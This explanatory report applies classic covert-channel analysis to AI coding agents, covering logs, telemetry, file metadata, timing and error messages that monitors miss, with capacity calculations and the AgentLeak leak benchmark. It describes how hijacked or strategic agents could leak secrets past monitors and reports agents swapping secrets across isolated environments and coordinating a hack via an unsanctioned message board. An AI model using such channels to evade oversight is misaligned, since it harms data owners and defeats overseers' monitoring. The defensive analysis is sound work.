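# Side effects that monitors of AI agents miss: logs, telemetry, file metadata, timing and error messages

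## What counts as a side effect, and Lampson's 1973 list of leaks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other programs and sending requests over a network. Companies often check agents with a monitor, which may be a person, an ordinary program or a second model. A control protocol is the set of rules for which of an agent's actions to allow, check, limit or record. Monitors tend to look at what the user asked for, such as an answer, a code change or an email. But an agent also changes other things that somebody can observe, and some of those changes can leak confidential information.

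Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models could run commands. In the early 1970s, many users shared one large computer, and a customer might run somebody else's program on private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from passing the data to the program's owner. His list of possible leaks also applies well to modern agents.

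### A coding agent and its side effects

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to a private repository (the store of a program's source code and its history) and asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some code, installs the packages the test needs, runs the test a few times, edits two files and returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The patch is the main output, which the company asked for and its monitor checks. Any other observable change the agent causes while working is a side effect.

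| Side effect | What it might reveal | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Log lines | File names, pieces of code, a password that some command printed | Anyone with access to the build machine or to the service that stores its logs |
| Telemetry (activity records that a program sends automatically to a collector) | Commands, timings, error reports, sometimes prompts | The maker of the agent or of a tool it runs, and whoever operates the collector |
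| Temporary files and their dates | What the agent worked on, and when | Other users and programs on the machine, and anyone who later receives a copy of the folder |
| Package downloads | Which libraries the project depends on | The package registry and, in less detail, the operators of the network in between |
| Run time | How much work the task took | Whoever started the task, and programs that share the machine |
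| Error messages | File paths, or whether a certain file exists | The user, readers of the logs, and any outside service that receives the report |

Whether a side effect leaks information depends as much on who observes it as on what it contains. A colleague who reads the logs may already be allowed to see everything in the repository, in which case nothing has leaked. A package registry is an outside party without that right. A monitor that reads only the patch can't see what reaches either of them.

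Everything in the table results from software working as intended. The agent contacts the registry because packages come from there, and the test runner writes a log because developers want one. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, made the same observation about military computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. A covert channel passes information in breach of the security policy, through something not meant to carry messages. In their experience, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Their examples include the lock a program places on data while reading it, to prevent changes partway through. A program with a lower clearance can detect the lock even though the lock is working correctly, so a search for bugs will not find channels of this kind.

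### Carelessness, hijacking and aims of the agent's own

An agent may leak information through carelessness. For example, it may print all its environment settings while debugging, including an access key, which then ends up in a log. An outsider may also have hijacked the agent by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent follows as an instruction when it reads material such as the documentation of a downloaded package. Finally, the agent may be acting on aims that neither the company nor an attacker gave it.

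A leak through carelessness or hijacking requires only that the agent make one mistake, by printing the key or obeying the planted text, while an outsider watches the right place. The outsider can usually read what arrives without any preparation by the agent.

To coordinate through a side effect, a second agent must also be able to observe it, recognise it as a signal and work out its meaning. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a deliberate channel in the era of shared computers required a hidden program to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period while a cooperating receiver ran at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. Proctor and Neumann allowed for a simpler case, in which the signal is so plain that a person can interpret it directly, without a receiving program. Millen reports that for many years nobody answered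 the question of whether a malicious party had ever tried this outside a laboratory, until Bob Morris replied with a single "Yes" at a workshop.

OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that agents exchanged synthetic secrets between environments meant to be isolated, during a red-team exercise the company had set up to test its own defences. The exercise shows that agents are able to do this, but it is little evidence that they are inclined to. An incident from July 2026 is better evidence of inclination. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

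### The seven leaks

In Lampson's setting, a customer gives private data to a service, which is a program, and wants the result back without the service's owner learning the data. In the running example, the software company is the customer and the coding agent is the service. The owner is harder to identify, because the firm that sells the agent often receives the prompts under contract anyway, and the party to worry about may be an attacker, a package registry or another customer. "Owner" is probably best read as whoever should not get the data.

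Even when the system blocks all unauthorised access, the service can harm the customer either by doing the job badly or by leaking data. Lampson noted that bad work leaves the customer with an incorrect result as evidence for a restitution claim, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

Failed tests, complaints and reverted patches reveal an agent's bad work but not its leaks. If the agent's patch is wrong, a test fails and the company knows within minutes, but if the agent writes an access key into a log on someone else's server, the test still passes and the repository is intact. A low count of reported leaks is therefore weak evidence that there were few. A control protocol has to record side effects as they happen, because nothing will prompt anyone to look for them later.

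Lampson numbered the possible leaks from 0 to 6, roughly from most obvious to most subtle. Each has a counterpart in the coding agent's work.

0. Memory. A service that remembers can collect data, wait for its owner to call it, and hand the data over. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a note taken in the private repository may resurface in a task for somebody else.

1. A permanent file. The service writes into its owner's directory, and the owner collects the file at leisure. A log that the agent's tools store on an outside server is much the same thing.

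2. A temporary file. Programs need scratch files, so the customer cannot reasonably forbid them. Yet the owner can check from time to time whether such a file exists, and learn something before the service finishes and the file disappears. The coding agent's scratch files have the same property. Another program on the machine may be unable to open them and still see that they exist, and when they last changed.

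3. A message. The service uses the system's own facility for sending messages between programs. Telemetry and package downloads belong here, since both send something to a machine that the company does not run.

4. The bill. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and the amount can encode data. Vendors that charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes need a usage record for every task, so the modern agent has a bill too. Restricting its form helps. An amount with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a bill in whole cents below $10.24 can carry 10 bits, and a bill in whole dollars from $1 to $8 can carry 3. Getting to zero takes more drastic measures. If the owner pays for the computer time, the amount of time used is a second bill of sorts, and it stops being one when the customer pays for the time directly.

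5. File locks. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service with mere permission to read a file can therefore affect what happens when its owner tries to write to it: the attempt succeeds or fails. Lampson included a short program to demonstrate that locks on three files are enough for a continuous stream of bits. Package managers and version-control tools lock files in a similar way, and a program that runs into such a lock gets an error message.

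6. System load. The service computes more or less, or uses the disk more or less, and another program notices the machine slowing down. The coding agent's counterpart is its run time and the load it puts on a shared build machine. This channel is noisy. Information theory nevertheless guarantees that some encoding will get the data through reliably, however slight the effect on the machine, provided that the effect is not zero. The rate may be very low.

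A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories contributed the lock and load entries on Lampson's list. These clever leaks attracted decades of research, but the simpler ones at the top of the list are more pressing for a careless agent, because an agent that makes a mistake puts readable text into a file or a message. Encoding a password in a bill takes deliberate effort.

### Three classes of channel

Lampson sorted the examples by what the information travels through. Storage is anything maintained by the supervisor (the operating system, in today's terms) that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. It covers every example on the list except the bill and the system load. Legitimate channels are those the service must use to do business, such as the bill. Covert channels, in the note's narrow sense, are those not meant to transfer information at all, such as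 the service's effect on system load.

For the coding agent, log lines and temporary files are storage channels. Telemetry is a legitimate channel if the company has agreed to it, and run time is a covert channel. Error messages don't fit a single category, because their text may be stored in a log, while the occurrence of an error can signal information the way a file lock does.

Storage looked like the easy class of leak. When another program wants to write to a file that the service is reading, the supervisor can switch the service to a copy, so the other program can't detect that the file was being read. The main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage. File locks, for example, are easy to overlook, but a lock is a value that one program can set and another can test. Identifying all the storage is harder in a coding agent's environment, where package caches, command histories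 and build services each keep their own state.

### Rules for confinement, and their price

Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, which prevents leak 0. His next rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This rule is sufficient by itself, but almost no useful program can follow it. Even opening a file is a call on the operating system, and the locks show that such a call can leak information. The operating system also acts without being called, when it moves memory to disk or divides up processor time. A coding agent under total isolation could not run the test that it has to fix.

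Transitivity is a more liberal rule that lets a confined program call a second program if the second is either trusted or also confined. "Trusted" means that the customer believes the program will neither leak the data nor help others to do so. This rule is demanding for agents. The coding agent starts a test runner, the test runner loads packages, and one of the packages may send usage statistics to its developers. If a company restricts only the agent's own process, the test runner and its packages remain unrestricted.

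The legitimate and covert channels of the confined program itself remain, and for these Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that the program puts into them. Customers would then write their own bills, which Lampson defended by pointing out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount and sends a purchase order, and the vendor can refuse the job. The software company could do something similar by fixing in advance which fields the telemetry contains and which packages the agent may fetch. Strictly, the agent would then have to fetch every package on the list each time, because the registry can observe which ones it chooses.

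Covert channels need one more rule, enforcement, because a program cannot simply declare its load on the machine. The supervisor must make the load match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. If the company releases every patch exactly ten minutes after the request, no one can learn anything from the run time, but a developer has to wait the full ten minutes even when the work takes two.

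All this depends on having a complete list of channels. Lampson treated his seven examples as a sufficient list for the sake of argument, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Researchers have since formally proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has no storage channels, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes. When that paper was written, no such proof existed for timing channels, in which the information lies in when something happens or how long it takes. The proof also covers only state that the kernel knows about. A telemetry service with permission to use the network is outside its scope, so the result helps the software company only a little.

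### Bounding capacity instead

Full enforcement may require a lot of resources. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson's closing suggestion was a less demanding alternative, limiting the capacity of the covert channels. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information. Most practical work took this approach, and evaluators later developed ways to measure the rate.

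Proctor and Neumann disliked the compromise. They thought most security officers care more about whether a secret gets out than how fast. They calculated that a noisy channel carrying only a millionth of a bit per second would still deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in almost twelve days. They accepted slow channels in special situations, such as when the data stops being secret before it arrives. Millen calculated that a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret for less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

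*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) raises a newer objection that concerns AI agents directly. It argues that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. The source code in a private repository may run to millions of bits, so nobody will ever reconstruct it from a leak of a few bits per task. But whether the product has an unpatched security hole is a single bit. If the sender and receiver both already know that this is the question that matters, the channel only has to carry the answer.

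According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only under at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not pick what to leak by the damage it would do.
- Sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The residual capacity, which is what remains after the defence, is below the entropy of the most damaging fact.

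Entropy here measures how uncertain the receiver is beforehand. For a yes-or-no fact with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is one bit at even odds and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Ordinary capacity reduction often meets the last condition when the harm is spread over a large body of data, but when the harm depends on one fact, meeting that condition amounts to removing the channel.

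The argument is theoretical, and part of it is old. Proctor and Neumann had already considered systems in which leaking one crucial yes-or-no answer is enough to do the damage, and the human author of a hidden program could always choose what to steal. The new part seems to be that an agent could make that choice while it runs, without anyone having programmed it to. For the software company, limiting how much data can leave reduces the expected damage from a careless agent, because such an agent doesn't leak strategically. The same limit helps much less against a hijacked agent, because the attacker chooses which question the leaked data answers.

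### How "covert channel" came to include storage

Lampson classed temporary files as storage, a separate category from covert channels. The term "covert channel" has since widened. Five definitions in the National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, a US government manual from 1993, show the change. Under Lampson's definition, a channel is covert if no one designed or intended it to transfer information. Three definitions from 1977 to 1983 are based on the mechanism: variables that describe the state of a resource, the policies by which a system allocates resources, and things that people do not normally regard as data objects. The last, from 1990, covers any communication that the security policy forbids.

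The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's evaluation standard of the 1980s, also defined covert channels by whether they violate policy. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* counts any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the policy. It divides them into storage channels, where one process writes a value and another reads it, and timing channels. This is now standard. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires two cooperating entities and a policy violation for a *covert channel*, and has a separate entry for *covert storage channel*. The boundary between storage and timing is less firm than the glossary suggests. Millen recalled a channel that used the position of a disk's arm and that researchers could describe as either type.

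By this definition, whether a side effect is covert depends on the company's policy. Telemetry sent to the agent's vendor is an authorised channel if the policy permits both the sending and the contents, but the same records are a breach if the policy forbids all outside contact.

The National Computer Security Center also concluded that covert channels matter only where the system enforces rules that a program cannot waive, a point that still seems under-appreciated. If a program may release its user's data through ordinary, permitted requests, there is no point in asking how it might leak the data covertly. A coding agent that runs with all of its user's permissions and an open network connection is in this position. Its operator should close the permitted paths before considering leaks through run times.

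### Covert channels and side channels

A side channel reveals information without any sender intending it. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), which traces the history of attacks on processors, distinguishes side-channel attacks, in which the sender is the victim, from covert-channel attacks, in which sender and receiver are both malicious. In an early side-channel attack, in the mid-1950s, eavesdroppers recorded the clicking of mechanical cipher machines and learned enough to break the encryption.

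The same side effect can be a side channel or a covert channel. If the coding agent takes longer on some kinds of code than on others, and an outsider learns something from the delay, the delay is a side channel. It becomes a covert channel when a hijacked agent stretches its run time on purpose. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016), a study of leaks through shared hardware, treats the capacity of the covert channel as the upper limit for the corresponding side channel, so closing the covert channel also closes the side channel. Buckley and colleagues concentrate on covert channels because a sender who actively helps is the worst case.

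When a company tests a well-behaved agent, it measures what leaks by accident, which may be far less than a hijacked agent could send through the same path. Conversely, a monitor that searches the agent's messages for signs of bad intent will miss a side channel, because the agent leaks that information unintentionally.

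## Secure Xenix: finding and measuring leaks through file tables and clocks

People have to find a covert channel before they can limit its capacity, and rules about who may read which file don't help much with finding it. Millen learned this at the research organisation MITRE, just after proving that an experimental operating-system kernel obeyed such rules. The kernel's designer explained in a meeting that a program holding secret data could use up the disk quota, and that a program without clearance could notice. Neither program broke a rule, because the rules covered data objects such as files, and nobody had counted the quota as one.

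*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the National Computer Security Center manual that lists the five definitions of "covert channel", sets out a US government procedure for such cases: identify the channels, measure them, handle them and test the result. Its main examples come from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix that ran on IBM personal computers and kept data at several security levels. In these examples, a process is a running program. The high process works on secret data and the low process has no clearance, so information may flow from low to high but not back.

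The main worry is a program hidden inside software that users of the high process trust. The users themselves are less of a concern because, as Gray pointed out in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, they could more easily pass notes in the park. A hijacked coding agent is like the high process, and any outsider who can observe what the agent changes is like the low process.

### Finding the channels

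A storage channel needs something that one process can change and another can view. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed using a table to look for such things. The analyst lists the system's operations along one side and the shared attributes along the other. A cell gets an M if the operation can modify the attribute and an R if the operation can reference it, meaning reveal something about it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* contain a very small example.

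| Shared attribute | Read | Write | Destroy | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file exists | R | | M | M |
| File size | R | M | M | M |
| Security level of the file | R | | M | M |

A row with both an M and an R deserves a closer look. Suppose a high process can create or delete a file, and a low process's read request gets a different response depending on whether the file exists. The file's existence can then carry a bit, even if the low process never sees the contents. The two processes also need some way to take turns.

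Next, the analyst adds indirect references. If one operation sets attribute x according to attribute y, anyone who can view x can learn about y. For example, if a test prints the size of a private file to a build log, a reader of the log learns the size without access to the file. The analyst can then discard a candidate if a legal channel already connects the two processes, if the information is useless, or if the sender and receiver are the same process, and treat the remaining candidates as potential channels.

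Kemmerer also intended the method for timing channels. The National Computer Security Center agreed in principle but found that the method gives no specific help with timing. UT Austin teaches it for storage channels only.

The table will be incomplete if the analyst doesn't know all the operations. The Center compared a table based on the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code for three internal variables of the file system. The table based on the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A list of a coding agent's side effects based on the vendor's documentation would probably have similar gaps.

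Studying the code takes a lot of work, though. One analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Reviewers also tend to overlook some code. In the evaluation of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, a significant amount of code had no matching formal specification, including the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. People considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, yet its variables could serve as storage channels. The logging and telemetry code in an agent's tools is very similar.

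Automated tools have the opposite problem and report too many possible leaks. One type follows every assignment in a program and flags those that might move data from a high variable to a low one. On SCOMP, such a tool could not prove 68 flows safe, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

Even a genuine flow may be useless for sending information. The Center therefore called the channels found by analysis "potential", and called a channel "real" only if there was a workable scenario for using it. In Secure Xenix, for example, a low process can tell when the table of open files is full. Starting a new process changes this table, which counts how many processes share each entry, but it doesn't take up a new entry, so a high process can't fill the table that way. Opening files does take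 up entries, so the table is a real channel for processes that open files.

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is a standard for proving that no channel exists. It requires that the low process observe exactly what it would have observed if the high process had never entered any input. The Center thought it best suited to showing that trusted processes are isolated from each other, and less suited to kernels with many shared variables.

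### Calculating the capacity of the inode table

Unix keeps a record called an inode for every file, and Secure Xenix held the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. When the table was full, an attempt to open another file failed. Processes at all security levels shared the table, so a low process that tried to open a file could tell whether a high process had filled the table. A failed attempt stood for 1 and a successful one for 0.

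The time needed to send a bit depends on the state of the table beforehand. On an IBM PS/2 Model 80, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching between processes took 3. Each bit needs two switches, or 6 milliseconds, because control has to pass to the receiver and back.

| Table before | Bit | Table after | File operations | Total time with switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
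| Full | 1 | Full | One failed open | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Not full | Close, open, close | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Not full | Open, close | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Full | Open, failed open | 30 ms |

The Center's exact method, which comes from a 1989 paper by Jonathan Millen, counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds when the table starts full, and N(t) the number when it starts with room. A message from the full state can begin with a 1, which leaves t − 18 milliseconds for the rest. It can also begin with a 0, which leaves t − 18.4 milliseconds and a table with room. The same reasoning applies to the other state, so

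F(t) = F(t − 18) + N(t − 18.4)

N(t) = N(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30)

Over long times both counts grow exponentially, in proportion to x^t for some number x. Substituting F(t) = A₁·x^t and N(t) = A₂·x^t, and then eliminating A₁ and A₂, gives

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

The exponent 48.4 is the sum of the two times the table takes to change state, 18.4 and 30. The largest solution is x ≈ 1.03357, so the number of possible messages grows by about 3.4% each millisecond. Choosing among M messages conveys log₂ M bits, so the capacity is 1000·log₂ x, or about 47.6 bits per second.

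A shortcut, B = b/(Tr + Ts + 2Tcs), also estimates the bandwidth. b is the number of bits per signal, normally 1. Tr is the average time to read a signal and reset the channel, Ts is the average time to set it, and Tcs is the time for one switch between processes. For the inode table these times are 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds. With Tcs counted twice, they total 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second. The shortcut averages the four times in the table, as if the sender used all four equally often. The exact result is slightly higher because a sender can choose an encoding that avoids the slow 30-millisecond case.

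The difference is under 1% for the inode table, but it can be much larger. Another channel in Secure Xenix used directories with a higher security level than their parent directory. Unix refuses to remove a directory that isn't empty, so the low process could infer from a refusal that the high process had put a file there. A successful removal took 180 milliseconds and a refusal about three seconds. The shortcut puts this channel's capacity at 0.572 bits per second, almost a quarter below the 0.744 that the exact equation gives with the same measurements. The Center's manual prints 0.512 as the exact result, which must be a mistake, because the exact method yields the maximum and so can't give less than the shortcut.

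The Center wanted the highest possible rate, so evaluators had to assume no noise, no other running processes, and no time lost synchronising sender and receiver. Ten to forty operations can change or reveal a typical Unix variable, and evaluators had to measure the fastest suitable ones. The results apply only to the configuration tested, since even adding memory to the same machine can change them.

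### What a rate means for a secret

A capacity in bits per second is hard to interpret until you divide the size of a secret by it, which gives the time needed to leak that secret. In the table below, 1 bit per second and 0.1 bits per second are the Orange Book's two lower thresholds.

| Secret | At 47.6 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 0.1 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question (1 bit) | 0.02 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
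| 64-bit key | 1.3 seconds | 1 minute 4 seconds | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 5.4 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 43 minutes |
| One megabyte of source code (8 million bits) | 47 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a capacity above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system should hardly be called secure if it leaks information as fast as a common device normally outputs it. The chapter accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most environments, since they are often deeply rooted in a system's design and slowing them down could cost a lot. It also recommends that, wherever possible, the system be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. Auditing does not have to slow the system, and it gives administrators a chance to detect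 a serious leak and respond.

These numbers are outdated. Millen stressed that they were only ever guidelines, and he traced the figure of 100 bits per second to a teletype model that had almost disappeared. By then, researchers also knew of nearly unavoidable channels through shared hardware that carry thousands of bits per second.

The National Computer Security Center conceded that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and argued that the right limits depend on the data. For example, suppose a system processes 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak roughly 17 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very likely catch a transmission that long. The Center considered this threat negligible. But if a system generates 64-bit keys, each valid for an eight-hour session,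 a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. For that system the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

A coding agent often handles both types of data. A limit that protects most of a private repository for months may protect an access key in it for only a few minutes.

### Removing or slowing a channel

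Designers can eliminate a channel by no longer sharing the resource behind it. If each security level has its own section of a table, the high process can fill only its own section. The disadvantage is that one section may be full while others are mostly empty. Some divisions have little downside, such as giving each level its own set of names for the objects that Unix processes use to communicate. Other changes would break existing software. For example, the directory channel would disappear if Unix let programs remove directories that contain files, but existing programs rely on those removals failing.

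When designers can't practically eliminate a channel, they can reduce its capacity. Most systems of the time numbered new processes consecutively. A low process could start two processes and tell from their numbers whether another had started in between, which made a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduces that rate to almost nothing with negligible overhead, as long as there are enough numbers to choose from.

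Delays suit channels that depend on exhausting a resource, such as the inode table, because the designer can delay only the error return. This affects only processes whose requests fail, which is rare in normal use. Suppose Secure Xenix waited one second before reporting that a file could not be opened. The two transitions that send a 1 would take 1,018 and 1,030 milliseconds. By the exact method, the capacity would drop from 47.6 to about 4.2 bits per second. It would not drop further because a sender could still use mostly 0s, which remain fast, and only an occasional 1. The shortcut gives 1.9, less than half the true value. Even with the delay, a 256-bit key would leak in about a minute.

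Another defence is to add noise by running extra processes that alter the shared variable at random, which can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity. For the inode table, that would leave about 12 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 22 seconds. The extra processes also slow the machine for everybody.

Timing channels need a different approach because the receiver depends on a clock. Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed "fuzzy time" for a secure kernel on the company's VAX computers. Fuzzy time adds noise to every clock a process can use. Hu was responding to a fast channel through the bus, the shared connection between processors and memory. A high process could slow the bus by flooding it with requests, and a low process could measure the slowdown a thousand times per second.

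As Gray describes it, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock signal, such as an interrupt or the arrival of data from a disk. It delivers these events together at random intervals that average 20 milliseconds. The low process then gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Because each processor has its own random clock, the high process has no information about when those readings happen, which should reduce the leak rate further. The slowdown was 5 to 6% of processor time.

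Fuzzy time also prevents programs that need accurate time from running properly, and it makes every request to a disk or network wait for the next tick. Gray noted that the published figures measured how much work the machine did but not how long users waited. For a coding agent, whose work consists largely of disk and network requests, the waiting might matter more.

### What auditing can detect

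Auditing leaves a channel open and tries to deter people from using it. For this to work, the records have to show that somebody used the channel and identify the sender and receiver. The National Computer Security Center also wanted a system that users could not circumvent and that raised no false alarms, which it recognised as very hard to achieve.

Covert channels are hard to audit mainly because using one looks like ordinary work. Programs open files all day, and the file table sometimes fills up in normal use. A single operation may both change a shared variable and reveal its value, so the audit records may not show which process was the sender. They also generally don't show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Auditors can't distinguish encrypted data from meaningless bits, except when the record shows a constant stream of 0s or 1s.

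Errors are somewhat easier to interpret. If an error has only one possible cause, such as a full inode table, the record identifies a process that received information about the table's state. A successful operation is more ambiguous because it may have used several shared variables or none that matter. Audit records of the time listed the process, the object, their security levels, the type of event and the outcome, but not the shared variable involved, so the Center advised adding it. With that information, auditors who have established that somebody used a channel can also estimate its speed. Auditing is still impractical for some timing channels through shared hardware.

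A coding agent's trace, the step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and results, can have the same gap. It may contain every command and its result without showing which cache entries, file dates or counters the command changed. A reader would then have to reconstruct those changes, and may not be able to.

The Orange Book required that a system be able to audit its storage channels, but not that anyone switch the auditing on. The Center admitted that this weakened the deterrent.

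### Testing a defence

Developers could estimate a channel's original capacity on paper, but after adding a defence they had to measure the residual capacity, which is harder than it sounds. For fuzzy time, Hu's team had to build a sender and a receiver and run them on the VAX system. They reported that the bus channel had dropped from over 1,000 bits per second to less than ten.

Gray objected that such a test gives only a lower bound on the channel's capacity. If the testers transmit n bits per second, a cleverer sender might transmit more. An upper bound requires a calculation like the one for the inode table, but neither Hu's team nor Gray could complete one. The receiver's readings depend on when the last random tick occurred, so the calculation has to consider whole sequences of signals, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in even a tenth of a second.

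Trostle (1993) analysed a model of fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per clock tick, with ticks averaging 20 milliseconds apart. This suggests that a sender could leak data considerably faster than the one in Hu's test, though it doesn't prove that the VAX leaked at 50 bits per second. Likewise, if a red team testing an agent extracts a few bits per second through a side effect, that rate is a minimum, and the company should not report it as the channel's capacity.

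Gray preferred a defence that allows the channel's capacity to be calculated exactly. At each tick of an ordinary, accurate clock, a random bit decides whether the bus controllers run in a secure or an insecure mode until the next tick. The proportion of secure intervals determines both the capacity and the loss of performance, and the secure mode can close the channel completely if the system's owner accepts that loss.

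### Several channels at once, and short secrets

Thresholds for individual channels don't limit the number of channels. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended adding the channels' capacities together, although the Center advised developers to consider it. For channels that run in parallel, the sum of their capacities is a simple approximation of the total. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below the threshold of 1 bit per second, but together they could carry 18 bits per second and leak a 256-bit key in about 14 seconds. Using channels one after another can also save time, because the sender can set several variables before control passes to the receiver.

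A coding agent could plausibly have twenty channels, since a single command may write a log line, change file dates, contact a package registry and send a telemetry record. These side effects don't all reach the same observer, so adding them all up would overstate the risk. A sensible control protocol would probably set a limit for each observer, covering all the side effects that observer can see.

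Capacity is an average rate over unlimited time, so it can also mislead when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, constructed a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, but it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units. Their other example, a channel that transmits 100 bits at once and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity.

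This second kind of channel may be common among agents, many of which run for only a few minutes. An agent that writes one password into one log line has no meaningful long-term rate. The Center called these channels transient and asked for an analysis whenever the amount of data could be large, which seems too lenient for passwords and keys.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for a message's length and how accurately it arrives. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* later drew a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that fail only if the leak continues at a high enough rate. For the first kind, a limit on total bits per task is more useful than a limit on bits per second. It still doesn't solve the problem, described by Proctor and Neumann and later by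 Schroeder de Witt, that leaking a single fact can be damaging.

### Covert channel analysis today

The method used on Secure Xenix is still taught. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security*, a lecture from May 2026, covers noninterference and the shared resource matrix, and gives the same basic advice to eliminate a channel if possible and otherwise reduce its capacity as far as possible.

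Official guidance is now less demanding. Covert channel analysis is control SC-31 in Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an online edition of the control, an organisation should identify potential storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum capacity. Optional enhancements cover testing whether some channels are exploitable, reducing their capacity, and measuring it in the system's real environment. The organisation chooses its own limit on capacity, and the Orange Book's thresholds no longer appear.

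NIST also publishes baselines, which are default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. None includes SC-31, so an organisation can implement the entire high baseline without looking for covert channels. NIST does consider covert channel analysis meaningful for systems that might let information cross between security domains, such as one that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. A coding agent with a private repository and internet access is in a similar position, but its operator would have to choose to add SC-31.

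NIST regards developers as best placed to find covert channels, because they know what their software shares and records. A coding agent depends on software from its vendor, the makers of its tools and the developers of the packages it installs. Each knows only part of the system, so whoever looks for covert channels in the whole system will need help from others.

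## AgentLeak: private data in agents' logs and internal messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often ordinary agents carelessly put private data in the wrong place as plain text, whereas covert channel analysis estimates how much a determined sender could leak. One case that prompted the work was a scheduling agent in a healthcare system that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The appointment confirmation it returned was clean, so anyone who checked only that would have approved the run.

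### What counts as a leak

AgentLeak is a benchmark of 1,000 test scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each scenario combines a task, such as booking a follow-up appointment, with a "vault" of private fields, such as the patient's name, diagnosis and social security number. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task needs only about three. Two experts from the relevant profession rated every field, and a field counted as necessary only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.

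If any other vault field turns up in a channel, that is a leak. In symbols, let V be the vault and A the fields the task needs. A leak occurs when some field v that is in V but not in A satisfies

sim(v, text in the channel) > 0.72

for at least one of seven channels. Here sim measures how closely the text matches the field in meaning, so a reworded diagnosis still counts.

| Channel | Counterpart for a coding agent | What the study tested |
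|---|---|---|
| Final output | The patch | All runs |
| Messages between agents | Instructions to a helper agent | All runs |
| Shared memory | Notes that several agents can read | All runs |
| Tool inputs | The contents of a command or web request | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | Activity records, including written reasoning | 100 scenarios per model |
| Tool outputs | Test results | A demonstration |
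| Artifacts | Files the agent creates | A demonstration |

The necessary fields can differ between channels. For example, an agent may be allowed to pass a field to another agent but not to save it in a file. The paper is inconsistent on this point because one of its definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised inside the system. If the scoring followed that definition, telling another agent the name of the patient who needed the appointment would count as a leak, and the internal rates below would be too high.

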